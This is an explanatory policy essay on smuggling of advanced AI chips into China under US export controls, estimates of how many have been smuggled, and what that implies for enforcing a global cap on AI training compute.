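# AI chip smuggling, existing chip stocks and the enforceability of a global compute cap

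## The US export controls and how banned chips reach China

AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 and B200, are processors built for training and running AI models in data centres. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China since October 2022, but large numbers have still reached China. This raises the question of whether a much broader rule, a global compute cap, could be enforced. A cap would forbid AI training runs, or unmonitored groups of chips, above a stated size anywhere in the world.

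The usual unit for a compute cap is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, which is the number of chips times their actual speed times the running time. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on the 16-bit numbers common in training, so a thousand of them running at 40 per cent of that speed for thirty days perform about 10²⁴ FLOP. Smuggled chips come in several models of very different speed, so researchers add them up in H100-equivalents (H100e), units of computing power equal to one H100. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a statistical study of smuggling, converts chips to H100e by their rate of 8-bit operations. By that measure, 400 of Nvidia's older A100s equal 126 H100e, and a single B200 equals more than two.

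### The rules since 2022

Export controls, in this context, are the US rules that require a licence to send advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, enforces them. The government has loosened them as well as tightened them:

- October 2022: BIS imposed licence requirements on chips above certain performance levels and on chip-making equipment. The stated purpose, which Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, quotes from the rule, was to hold back China's "military modernization, including nuclear weapons development", as well as its intelligence work and surveillance.
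- October 2023: BIS tightened the controls and widened their scope.
- April 2025: BIS added the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. China had by then imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, about 220,000 H100e by Epoch AI's count.
- July 2025: the United States lifted the H20 restriction. China afterwards restricted H20 imports itself.
- December 2025: President Trump decided to allow sales of the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. BIS put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026 with a rule in the Federal Register (2026).
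- 19 November 2026: a rule on remote access took effect. Exporters now need a licence to supply data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, as EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reported on 1 December. The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning the risk that chips are redirected from their declared buyer or destination to a forbidden one. It confirms the exemption for buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States, but requires reports on those sales, a condition the news report doesn't mention.

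### Smuggling, licensed sales and rented chips

Commentators often use "leakage" to mean smuggling, licensed sales of weaker chips, or the rental of chips located in other countries, but only smuggling evades the export controls.

The US export controls allow Nvidia to sell H200s to Chinese companies under a licence. Under the January 2026 rule, BIS reviews licence applications for chips up to roughly the level of the H200 case by case, whereas it previously presumed it would deny them. The exporter must certify, among other things, that its shipments of the product to China and Macau will total no more than half of its shipments to US customers, and an independent US laboratory must test samples before export. The administration allows the sales in exchange for a cut of the revenue, according to the Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia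 Chips to China* (2026).

Companies asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868 from Nvidia and AMD, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026. Officials marked the entries "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so the records don't show how many chips arrived. Still, the number approved in those six months is of the same order as Epoch AI's central estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025, about 660,000 H100e.

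Chinese companies can also rent chips that never enter China, by paying a data centre in, say, Malaysia for time on its machines. Epoch AI left such rentals out of its smuggling estimate because, as of April 2026, US rules generally permitted them, subject to sanctions screening and some limits on end use. Since November, exporters have needed a licence if they know that a data centre will supply companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Regulators calculate this by multiplying a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

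Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients, adds that linked data centres count together towards the threshold. Rentals below the threshold need no licence under the new control. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The lawyers also dispute BIS's assertions in the rule about the legal status of earlier rentals, calling them "contestable".

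Licensed sales and rentals are poor evidence about whether a government can enforce a rule it means to enforce, because Washington chose to permit them and can withdraw that permission, as it partly did in November. But the rentals also show that a cap would fail even without smuggling if it counted only the chips inside a country's borders and ignored those its companies rented elsewhere.

### The smuggling chain and its checks

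In the known cases, a front company outside China typically orders servers, the machines that hold the chips, and falsely claims to be the end user. It takes delivery in a transit country, often in Southeast Asia. The servers then go on to China, where brokers sell them. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from a Washington think tank, distinguishes shell companies, which buy fairly small quantities from resellers, from real cloud businesses, which buy in bulk from server makers or chip designers and pass on only part of what they buy. The cloud businesses are harder to catch because they have a legitimate reason to own thousands of chips.

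Chip designers, server makers and distributors are supposed to find out who the customer is and whether the end-user statement is believable. BIS reviews licence applications and can inspect goods after delivery. But until November 2026, licensing officers never reviewed many of these sales, because the declared destination did not require a licence. Prosecutors in a Los Angeles case said this was true of shipments labelled for Malaysia or Singapore, whose paperwork looked valid when they left the United States.

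Oversight is weaker after the first sale. In June 2025, CNAS recommended that BIS require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. No such requirement existed at the time. Nobody in China checks on the US government's behalf, since selling export-controlled chips is legal there, as Epoch AI notes.

Sellers stop some orders. Prosecutors allege, but have not proved, that in October 2023 three men used sham buyers in Thailand to place a $170 million order for 750 servers, 600 of which held chips that needed a licence for export to China. Gerut reports that one company's compliance controls blocked the purchase and that a second alleged attempt, for 500 servers, also failed.

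### The Supermicro case

The largest US prosecution so far concerns servers made by Supermicro, an American company. In March 2026 prosecutors unsealed an indictment against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a Supermicro co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The Justice Department's announcement, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, does not name the manufacturer, but press reports identify it. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro or Nvidia.

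A Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1" in the indictment, spent $2.5 billion on the manufacturer's servers in 2024 and 2025, allegedly at the defendants' direction. News reports often give that figure as the size of the smuggling scheme, but prosecutors specifically allege that at least about $510 million of servers went to China, between late April and mid-May 2025. They also allege that most of the servers Company-1 ordered ended up there, so Epoch AI estimates the diverted total at between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. It converts the full $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips. At the same average price, $510 million would buy roughly 16,000.

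The manufacturer had a compliance team to catch this. But two of the three accused held senior posts at the manufacturer, and prosecutors allege that the defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false records to get the orders through internal approval. In August 2025 the team audited Company-1's purchases and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors allege that the auditors saw non-working replicas and that the real servers had already left for China. Sun and another broker then allegedly prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025. The Justice Department calls this an attempt to pass the inspection and does not report what the inspectors concluded. Epoch AI notes that BIS put a hold on shipments to Company-1 at some point long before the indictment became public.

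If the allegations are right, counting machines in a warehouse was a useless check. Switching them on would have exposed the replicas at once.

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate the export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to a Reuters report summarised in China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). His plea agreement, which EconoTimes dates to 12 November, requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask for it. The court will sentence him on 8 September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Prosecutors say Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large. Sun's plea is good evidence that a conspiracy existed, but no jury has yet tested the dollar figures or the case against Liaw.

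### Other cases

In a Houston case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, according to the Justice Department statement quoted in Axios' *DOJ* (2025). Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips as having reached China. Investigators seized more than $50 million in Nvidia equipment and cash, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. In December 2025 prosecutors announced charges against two more men. TechRadar's *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips* noted that the announcement came just after Trump authorised Nvidia to sell its chips to China. Within weeks, companies could apply for a licence to ship the H200, one of the models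 Hsu had admitted smuggling.

Other US cases vary widely in size. Prosecutors say a sham property company in Tampa, Florida, sent 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025, and that law enforcement broke up two further attempts. In October 2026 federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company. They accuse him of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers with Nvidia components to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

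Governments in the transit region have also pursued suspected smugglers. Singapore arrested three people in 2025 on suspicion of diverting servers worth $390 million, according to CNAS. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chip had entered China. Nvidia employees are reportedly among the accused (Dent 2026, *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*). The Taiwanese case had not reached a verdict by the start of December.

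The biggest gap in the public record concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that appears to be separate from Company-1. Bloomberg's reporters, quoted by Epoch AI, found that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips for at least $4.6 billion between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The reporting does not establish where the other 50,000 chips are. The evidence comes from journalism rather than an indictment, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

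## How many chips have been smuggled

There is no public count of the AI chips smuggled into China, so every published total is an extrapolation from court cases, press reports and online advertisements. Researchers mostly produce these totals with Monte Carlo simulation. They choose a plausible range for each unknown, such as the number of sellers, then draw random values from the ranges many thousands of times and calculate a total each time. The median is the middle result, and a 90 per cent interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5 per cent. The interval is only as reliable as the chosen ranges, and several of those are guesses.

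### The forecasts of 2023

An early forecast came from Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They expected the number of controlled chips reaching China in 2023 to be in the hundreds, with a 95 per cent interval of 25 to 5,000. For 2025 they simulated two routes, on the assumption that buyers linked to China set out to smuggle on a large scale and that governments added no new countermeasures:

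- Shell companies with small orders: 1,500 Nvidia chips in the year (10 to 190,000).
- Real cloud companies used as fronts, with bulk orders: 14,000 (900 to 210,000).

Their overall forecast for 2025 was 5,500 chips, with an interval of 150 to 200,000. They set it well below the cloud-front figure partly because they suspected large-scale smuggling is harder in practice than it looks.

Later the same month, CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, summarised and extended this research. Fist and Grunewald guessed that hundreds of chips, or plausibly the low thousands, would be smuggled into China in 2023. They thought a concerted effort could bring in thousands to tens of thousands a year, and gave even odds that such an effort in 2024 would bring in more than 12,500. They proposed that enforcement aim to limit smuggling to tens or hundreds of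 chips a year, well below the needs of a single AI lab.

Both forecasts now look far too low. The same two CNAS researchers later put the 2024 figure at about 140,000 chips, eleven times their even-odds forecast. For 2025, Epoch AI's median estimate is 280,000 chips, about fifty times the IAPS forecast and above the top of its interval. These later figures are estimates too, so the size of the error is uncertain, but its direction is clear. Part of the cause is that until October 2023 Chinese companies could legally buy the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower connections between chips, and so had less reason to smuggle. In written testimony to the House science committee, Allen said he had found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before that month. Industry sources told him that large H100 smuggling operations were under way by early 2024.

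### The CNAS estimate for 2024

Grunewald and Fist's June 2025 paper for CNAS uses four lines of evidence. The first is precedent. Shipments of US chips from China to Russia rose from $51 million in 2021 to over $570 million in 2022, despite sanctions. The second is incentive. The best banned chip was about seven times as fast for AI training as the best one China could legally import, and of 22 notable models developed only in China, just two were trained on Chinese chips. Precedent and incentive make smuggling likely but don't show how many chips were smuggled. The paper's quantities come from the other two lines of evidence, which are online advertisements and reports from six news outlets that described single transactions of up to 4,800 chips.

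Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese platforms, Baidu Tieba, JD.com and Taobao, and found 132 listings for controlled chips, 57 for servers and 75 for individual cards. Some sellers on Baidu Tieba stated their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips for server sellers and 400 for card sellers. Multiplying these averages by the number of listings gives 98,400, close to the paper's figure of around 100,000 H100s in stock in December 2024. This method is valid only if sellers who didn't state their stock held as much, on average, as those who did. Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and suspect that some listings were fake, while the largest deals probably never appear online. They treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists.

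The estimate comes from a model of the same two routes as in 2023, shell companies and cloud fronts. For shell companies, the model multiplies the number of sellers by the chips each one sells. The *Wall Street Journal* had found about 70 sellers and made contact with 25, so the model uses a range of 38 to 150, roughly half to double the number found. Sales per seller range from 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. For cloud fronts, the model assumes one to ten companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 per cent of them.

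They then gave a 75 per cent chance that only the shell-company route mattered in 2024, a 20 per cent chance that smugglers used both routes, and a 5 per cent chance that the whole framework is wrong. The resulting median estimate was around 140,000 chips.

Published versions of the range around that median differ. The paper gives 10,000 to "several hundred thousand", with no confidence level. One later summary of Grunewald and Fist's simulation reports a 90 per cent interval of about 17,500 to 780,000. Another gives the interval as 20,000 to 800,000 in its text and 17,000 to 772,000 in its table. The small differences between these intervals look like the result of rounding or repeated runs of the simulation. On any of these versions, the paper's statement that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 smuggled chips is too strong. The model supports only the weaker claim, which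 Grunewald and Fist make elsewhere, that a figure above 100,000 is more likely than not.

If the range is right, smuggled chips supplied 1 to 40 per cent of the training computing power China acquired in 2024, with a median estimate of 10 per cent. For inference (running finished models), they supplied 1 to 30 per cent, with a median estimate of 6 per cent. The inference share is lower because China's total includes about a million H20s that Nvidia reportedly shipped legally that year, and the H20 is much better at inference than at training.

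### Epoch AI's two counts

In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways, by counting chips diverted from the legitimate supply chain and by counting chips resold on their way to Chinese users. The two totals should be roughly the same, because a smuggled chip has to be diverted and then resold.

Epoch AI starts its diversion count with a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. These cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The Supermicro case accounts for about 141,000 H100e and the Megaspeed case for about 111,000, together nearly nine-tenths of the H100e total. Epoch AI discounts the cases for false or exaggerated allegations, allowing for anything from zero to 50,000 chips in Megaspeed's case, and then scales the result up for undetected smuggling. The resulting median estimate is about 530,000 H100e, with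 a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The resale count follows the shell-company half of the CNAS model. Epoch AI kept the range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and widened it to between 20 and 200 for 2025, when fewer reporters were counting sellers. It also raised the ceiling on sales per seller for April to July 2025, while the H20 was banned. In those months, according to the *Financial Times*, smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips, and a single dealer handled almost $400 million. Because some Chinese companies arrange their own imports without a broker, Epoch AI assumed that 82 per cent (57 to 96 per cent) of smuggled chips pass through sellers. The median resale estimate is about 700,000 H100e (230,000 to 2.3 million).

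A simplified calculation for one year illustrates the resale method. It uses the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that could as easily be double as half. The middle of 38 to 150 sellers is about 75, and the middle of 204 to 12,000 chips per seller is about 1,565. Multiplying these gives about 118,000 chips, and dividing by 0.82 gives about 144,000. The answer is sensitive to what counts as a typical seller, because a few very large dealers raise the average well above the middle value. If sales follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for such lopsided quantities, and 95 per cent of sellers fall in that range, the average seller moves about 2,700 chips a year and the total is close to 250,000.

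Epoch AI combined the two counts by averaging their random draws, giving more weight to the diversion count. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100e smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. At the top of the interval, smuggling would have supplied most of China's AI computing power.

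Much of the growth in smuggled computing power from 2024 to 2025 came from faster chips. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the number of smuggled chips rose by two-thirds, from 169,000 to 280,000, while their computing power tripled, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100e, because about half of the 2025 chips were B200s or the newer B300s.

### ChinaTalk's lower figure

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that 452,000 H100e were smuggled over the same two years, with a 90 per cent interval of 193,500 to about 1.35 million. For 2024, the analyst, Aqib Zakaria, took the CNAS median of 140,000 chips and counted each chip as one H100e, reasoning that smugglers would bother only with the best models. Epoch AI instead converts the CNAS figure to about 103,000 H100e, because the CNAS model included many older A100s. For 2025, Zakaria's own simulation gave a median of 312,000 H100e. News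 of the Supermicro charges in March 2026 had raised that median by 30 per cent, from 240,000.

| Source | Period | Central figure | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Aird, forecast of 2023 | 2025 | 5,500 chips | 150 to 200,000 (95%) |
| CNAS, June 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 chips | about 17,000 to 800,000 (90%) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 193,500 to 1.35 million (90%) |
| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million (90%) |

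The ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates differ mostly for 2025, when Epoch AI assumed a larger share of the newest chips. Each median is well within the other's interval. ChinaTalk also estimated the rest of China's supply at about 460,000 H100e of legal imports and 904,000 H100e of Chinese-made chips. By ChinaTalk's estimates, smuggled chips make up a quarter of the computing power in China, compared with a third in Epoch AI's.

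### Shared evidence

These totals are not independent, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. ChinaTalk adopted the CNAS figure for 2024 unchanged. Epoch AI took its main ranges for the resale count from CNAS, and it thanks Grunewald, Fist and Zakaria for comments on its draft.

The underlying press reports overlap as well. The CNAS paper and both of Epoch AI's lists include the $120 million order for 2,400 H100s, first reported by *The Information*, and a $103 million deal reported by the *New York Times*. Allen's testimony draws on the same investigation by *The Information*. Allen says that eight smuggling networks each showed evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million, while CNAS describes interviews with eight smugglers and doesn't make that claim about each of them. If the reporters were misled, several of the estimates are wrong for the same reason.

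This matters most for Epoch AI's blend, which averages the two counts. Averaging narrows the interval because a very high draw in one count rarely coincides with a very high draw in the other. That narrowing is justified to the extent that the counts have different sources of error. But five of the press cases are on both lists, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the servers the *Financial Times* found on sale in China may include some from the Supermicro case. The interval should therefore probably be somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

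Few of the allegations have gone through court. When Epoch AI made its list, the Houston plea deal covered 1,776 of the roughly 157,000 chips. Sun's guilty plea in October 2026 has since strengthened the Supermicro case, but it does not establish how many servers were diverted.

### The detection rate

The largest uncertainty in the diversion count is the share of smuggling that has been discovered. Suppose, for illustration, that 150,000 of the 282,000 H100e on Epoch AI's list arrived in China. If investigators and reporters have found a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is 150,000 divided by 0.25, or 600,000 H100e. If they have found 80 per cent, it is about 190,000, and if they have found a tenth, it is 1.5 million, about eight times as much.

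Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI chose a median of 25 per cent, drawing on detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent, but a note on the same page gives 10 to 60 per cent. Using 60 per cent as the upper limit raises the lowest total in the illustration to 250,000.

The comparison with fraud makes some sense, because chip smuggling leaves invoices, shipping records and end-user statements, so catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments. Drug seizures reveal much less about the past. But tax and accounting fraud investigators can usually demand records from whoever ended up with the money, while American officials have little access to the chips' final users. CNAS reports that Chinese law and a US-China agreement limit what BIS can investigate inside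 China, and that BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Both facts suggest a lower detection rate for chip smuggling than for fraud.

Using a single detection rate for all smuggling may also make the total too high. Large schemes are probably easier to notice than small ones, and two large schemes dominate the list. If most schemes of that size have already been discovered, multiplying the two by four adds several that don't exist. But large schemes can also escape notice. The $120 million order was big enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia, and the broker had rented space in a Malaysian data centre to get past such checks.

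The rate also depends on who is looking. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data for explicit mentions of restricted Nvidia chips. It found 56 chips bought by Chinese universities and research institutes and 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. At the average price in the Supermicro case, roughly $31,000 a chip, those shipments would have held about 430 chips. Together, the purchases and shipments amount to about a thousandth of Epoch AI's central estimate of the number smuggled. C4ADS considers its findings almost certainly an understatement, and they show that little of the trade is visible in documents that name the product.

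### Nvidia's denials

Nvidia has disputed that many chips have been smuggled. The company told reporters that it insists that customers and partners follow the export controls, and that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit". According to Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, insisted for years that there was no evidence of AI chip smuggling. Lawfare contrasts the company's denial with a three-hour documentary by Steve Burke of the hardware channel Gamers Nexus, who traced the smuggling chain and found people in mainland China willing to discuss it on the record.

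The guilty pleas in Houston and Manhattan contradict this general denial. Nvidia's statements about particular cases deserve more weight, because it has sales and service records that outside researchers lack. After visiting more of Megaspeed's warehouses, the company said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips that its earlier audit could not find. If so, Epoch AI's list shrinks from 282,000 H100e to about 171,000. Epoch AI's estimate would fall by less, because it had already discounted this case.

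There are reasons to doubt Nvidia's account, however. Nvidia hasn't published the number it found at the additional sites. It told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia also has an interest in the answer, since proof of large-scale smuggling could lead to tighter controls on its sales in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips.

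### Evidence since April 2026

Some newer reporting would raise the estimates. Grunewald relays a report in *The Information* that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion, which took about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. That is more chips than in Epoch AI's entire case list. Adding the two figures would be a mistake, because the claim rests on two anonymous sources who know the executive, and nobody outside knows how far these shipments overlap with Megaspeed's purchases or with other known cases.

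Grunewald estimated in November 2026 that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's figures for the same two categories, including about a million H100e of chips rented abroad, add up to slightly more than half. Licensed sales had changed these shares little by then. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China since Washington allowed them in December 2025.

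The most useful new check, Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for Epoch AI, compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025, so it doesn't depend on the court cases or the detection rate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers would produce such a gap if they hid the goods when they left Malaysia and declared them on arrival in China, where selling them is legal.

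At the Supermicro price, the missing $3.2 billion would buy roughly 100,000 chips. Some of the gap may not be smuggling, because customs agencies sometimes classify or value the same shipment differently. But the comparison covers only servers on a single route, so it would miss chips smuggled through other countries. It can't show whether the total is nearer 300,000 H100e or 1.5 million, but it makes a total in the low tens of thousands, as the 2023 forecasters expected, very unlikely.

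## The case that smuggling and existing stocks make a cap unenforceable

The argument from chip smuggling to a global compute cap has three premises:

1. The American export controls target only a small group of countries, and American companies design most of the world's AI chips, but several hundred thousand H100e probably reached China anyway.
2. A cap would have to work in every country, including those whose governments dislike it.
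3. An export control can leak and still slow a rival, but a single hidden cluster, meaning a large enough group of chips that inspectors don't know about, would defeat a cap.

If a narrow rule with a powerful backer leaks this much, the argument goes, a much broader rule that can't afford leaks will fail.

The smuggling estimates support the first premise, and CNAS judged in 2025 that smuggling "significantly undermines" the American restrictions. There is also good evidence that leaky controls can still slow a rival. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies had officially bought just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2025. Smuggled chips would add about three percentage points. Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that smuggling could supply the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap with the largest American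 companies.

Chinese developers still run short of computing power. According to the Asia Society, Zhipu AI had to cut new sign-ups for its coding product to a fifth of their earlier daily level because demand overwhelmed its servers. The American Action Forum draws a similar lesson from the Cold War, when Western export controls delayed rivals from getting technology but didn't stop them. Partial success of this kind could be enough for a cap meant only to buy time, but not for one meant to prevent even a single dangerous training run, so the third premise depends on the cap's purpose.

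Few writers argue outright that smuggling makes a cap unenforceable. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) comes closest, citing widespread smuggling and concluding that "any single point of control will be circumvented". But it still recommends compute thresholds, combined with limits on the use of finished models and checks on cloud customers, because evading all three at once is harder. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists smuggling among the ways around limits on computing power, but it is mainly about access to AI models.

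Other sceptics point to distrust between governments. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* doubts that Washington would accept a freeze if it could not confirm Beijing's compliance. In September 2026 President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that America must stay ahead of China. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the executive who had proposed a slowdown conceded that a verifiable US-China limit might be unachievable.

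In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) connects this distrust with the difficulty of detection. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Daley expects opponents of a compute threshold to present every imaginable evasion as proof that the whole agreement is unverifiable. Evidence of chip smuggling could help them block a treaty even if it didn't prove that the treaty was unverifiable.

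### Chips already sold

Tracking new chips leaves out the ones already sold. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study for the Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into three tasks: controlling the chips in monitored sites, tracking new chips, and finding undeclared chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first. They expect the other two tasks to remain feasible even under a low cap, partly because so few companies can make advanced chips.

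Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock at 20.2 million "frontier AI chips", using Epoch AI's data, which run to the end of 2025. Epoch AI attributed 15.7 million of these to named companies. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belonged to Chinese customers and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

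The 15.7 million "chips" in the study are H100 equivalents (H100e), a measure of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 14.3 million H100e, or 71 per cent of the world's 20.2 million. Adding its estimates of 0.55 million for the AI developer xAI and 0.85 million for the cloud company CoreWeave gives exactly the study's figure. The number of physical chips can be quite different. CoreWeave's H100e consist of about 520,000 processors, and a hidden cluster of a million H100e would need only about 400,000 of Nvidia's B200s.

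Epoch AI's attribution is also less exact than "traced" suggests. Epoch AI mostly divides chip sales among the big customers using financial disclosures and analysts' estimates, without inspecting the chips. Knowing who owns the chips is also not enough to locate them. Epoch AI had identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the stock, although its search covered only large sites.

Most of the chips with unlisted owners probably have ordinary uses. Epoch AI thinks that many belong to dozens of smaller cloud companies, and others to businesses, research laboratories and projects backed by non-US governments. The smuggled chips are probably in this group too, because Epoch AI assumes that none of the chips it counts as sold to the largest American buyers ended up in China. Its central estimate of 660,000 H100e for smuggled chips would be about a fifth of the 3.4 million with unlisted owners,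 and could be most of the million that investigators might never find.

The stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggested that it would grow two- to threefold in 2026. That would bring it to 40 to 60 million H100e by the end of the year. If one in twenty remained untraced, two to three million H100e would be missing. Epoch AI also estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were in operation, and chips in storage draw no power that could reveal them.

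### The level of the cap

Whether a million untraced H100e could break a cap depends on where the cap is set. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, four of which name a ceiling on training runs:

- 10²⁴ FLOP: Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI.
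- 10²⁵ FLOP: one other proposal from 2025.
- 10²⁷ FLOP: *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is over MIRI's ceiling. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a fifteenth of the highest ceiling.

At 40 per cent of peak speed, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second for each H100e, clusters of different sizes would reach the three ceilings in these times:

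| Cluster | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100e | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100e | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100e | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |
| 660,000 H100e | 1 hour | 11 hours | 44 days |

The bottom row supposes that somebody gathered all the smuggled chips in one place.

The longest times in the table are unrealistic, because a slow run is eventually overtaken by one that starts later with better chips, better algorithms and more money. In the MIRI paper *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) puts the longest worthwhile run at 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I) years. The three terms are the natural logarithms of the annual growth factors for hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. Hardware efficiency now grows 1.37-fold a year, software efficiency threefold and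 spending 3.5-fold, which gives a limit of about four and a half months. For a strict treaty, Rahman assumes annual growth of 6, 50 and 3 per cent respectively, which gives about two years.

In two years, about 40 H100e could reach 10²⁴ FLOP and 400 could reach 10²⁵, but 10²⁷ would take about 40,000. The smuggled chips could therefore supply more than 16,000 clusters large enough to exceed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, but only about 16 large enough to exceed a cap of 10²⁷.

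### Finding hidden clusters

Koopmanschap and Barten find that most facilities with at least about 10,000 H100e are detectable if their owners don't try to hide them. A facility of that size draws around 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which is visible in satellite images. Smaller facilities are much harder to detect because there are many more of them and they look more like ordinary buildings. The study cites estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

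The 10,000 figure rests on a single open-source study, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. Its classifier recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four smaller ones. The study shows that a data centre of 10,000 H100e can be detected, but it doesn't establish the smallest size that a more determined search could find. Intelligence agencies may well be able to detect smaller ones.

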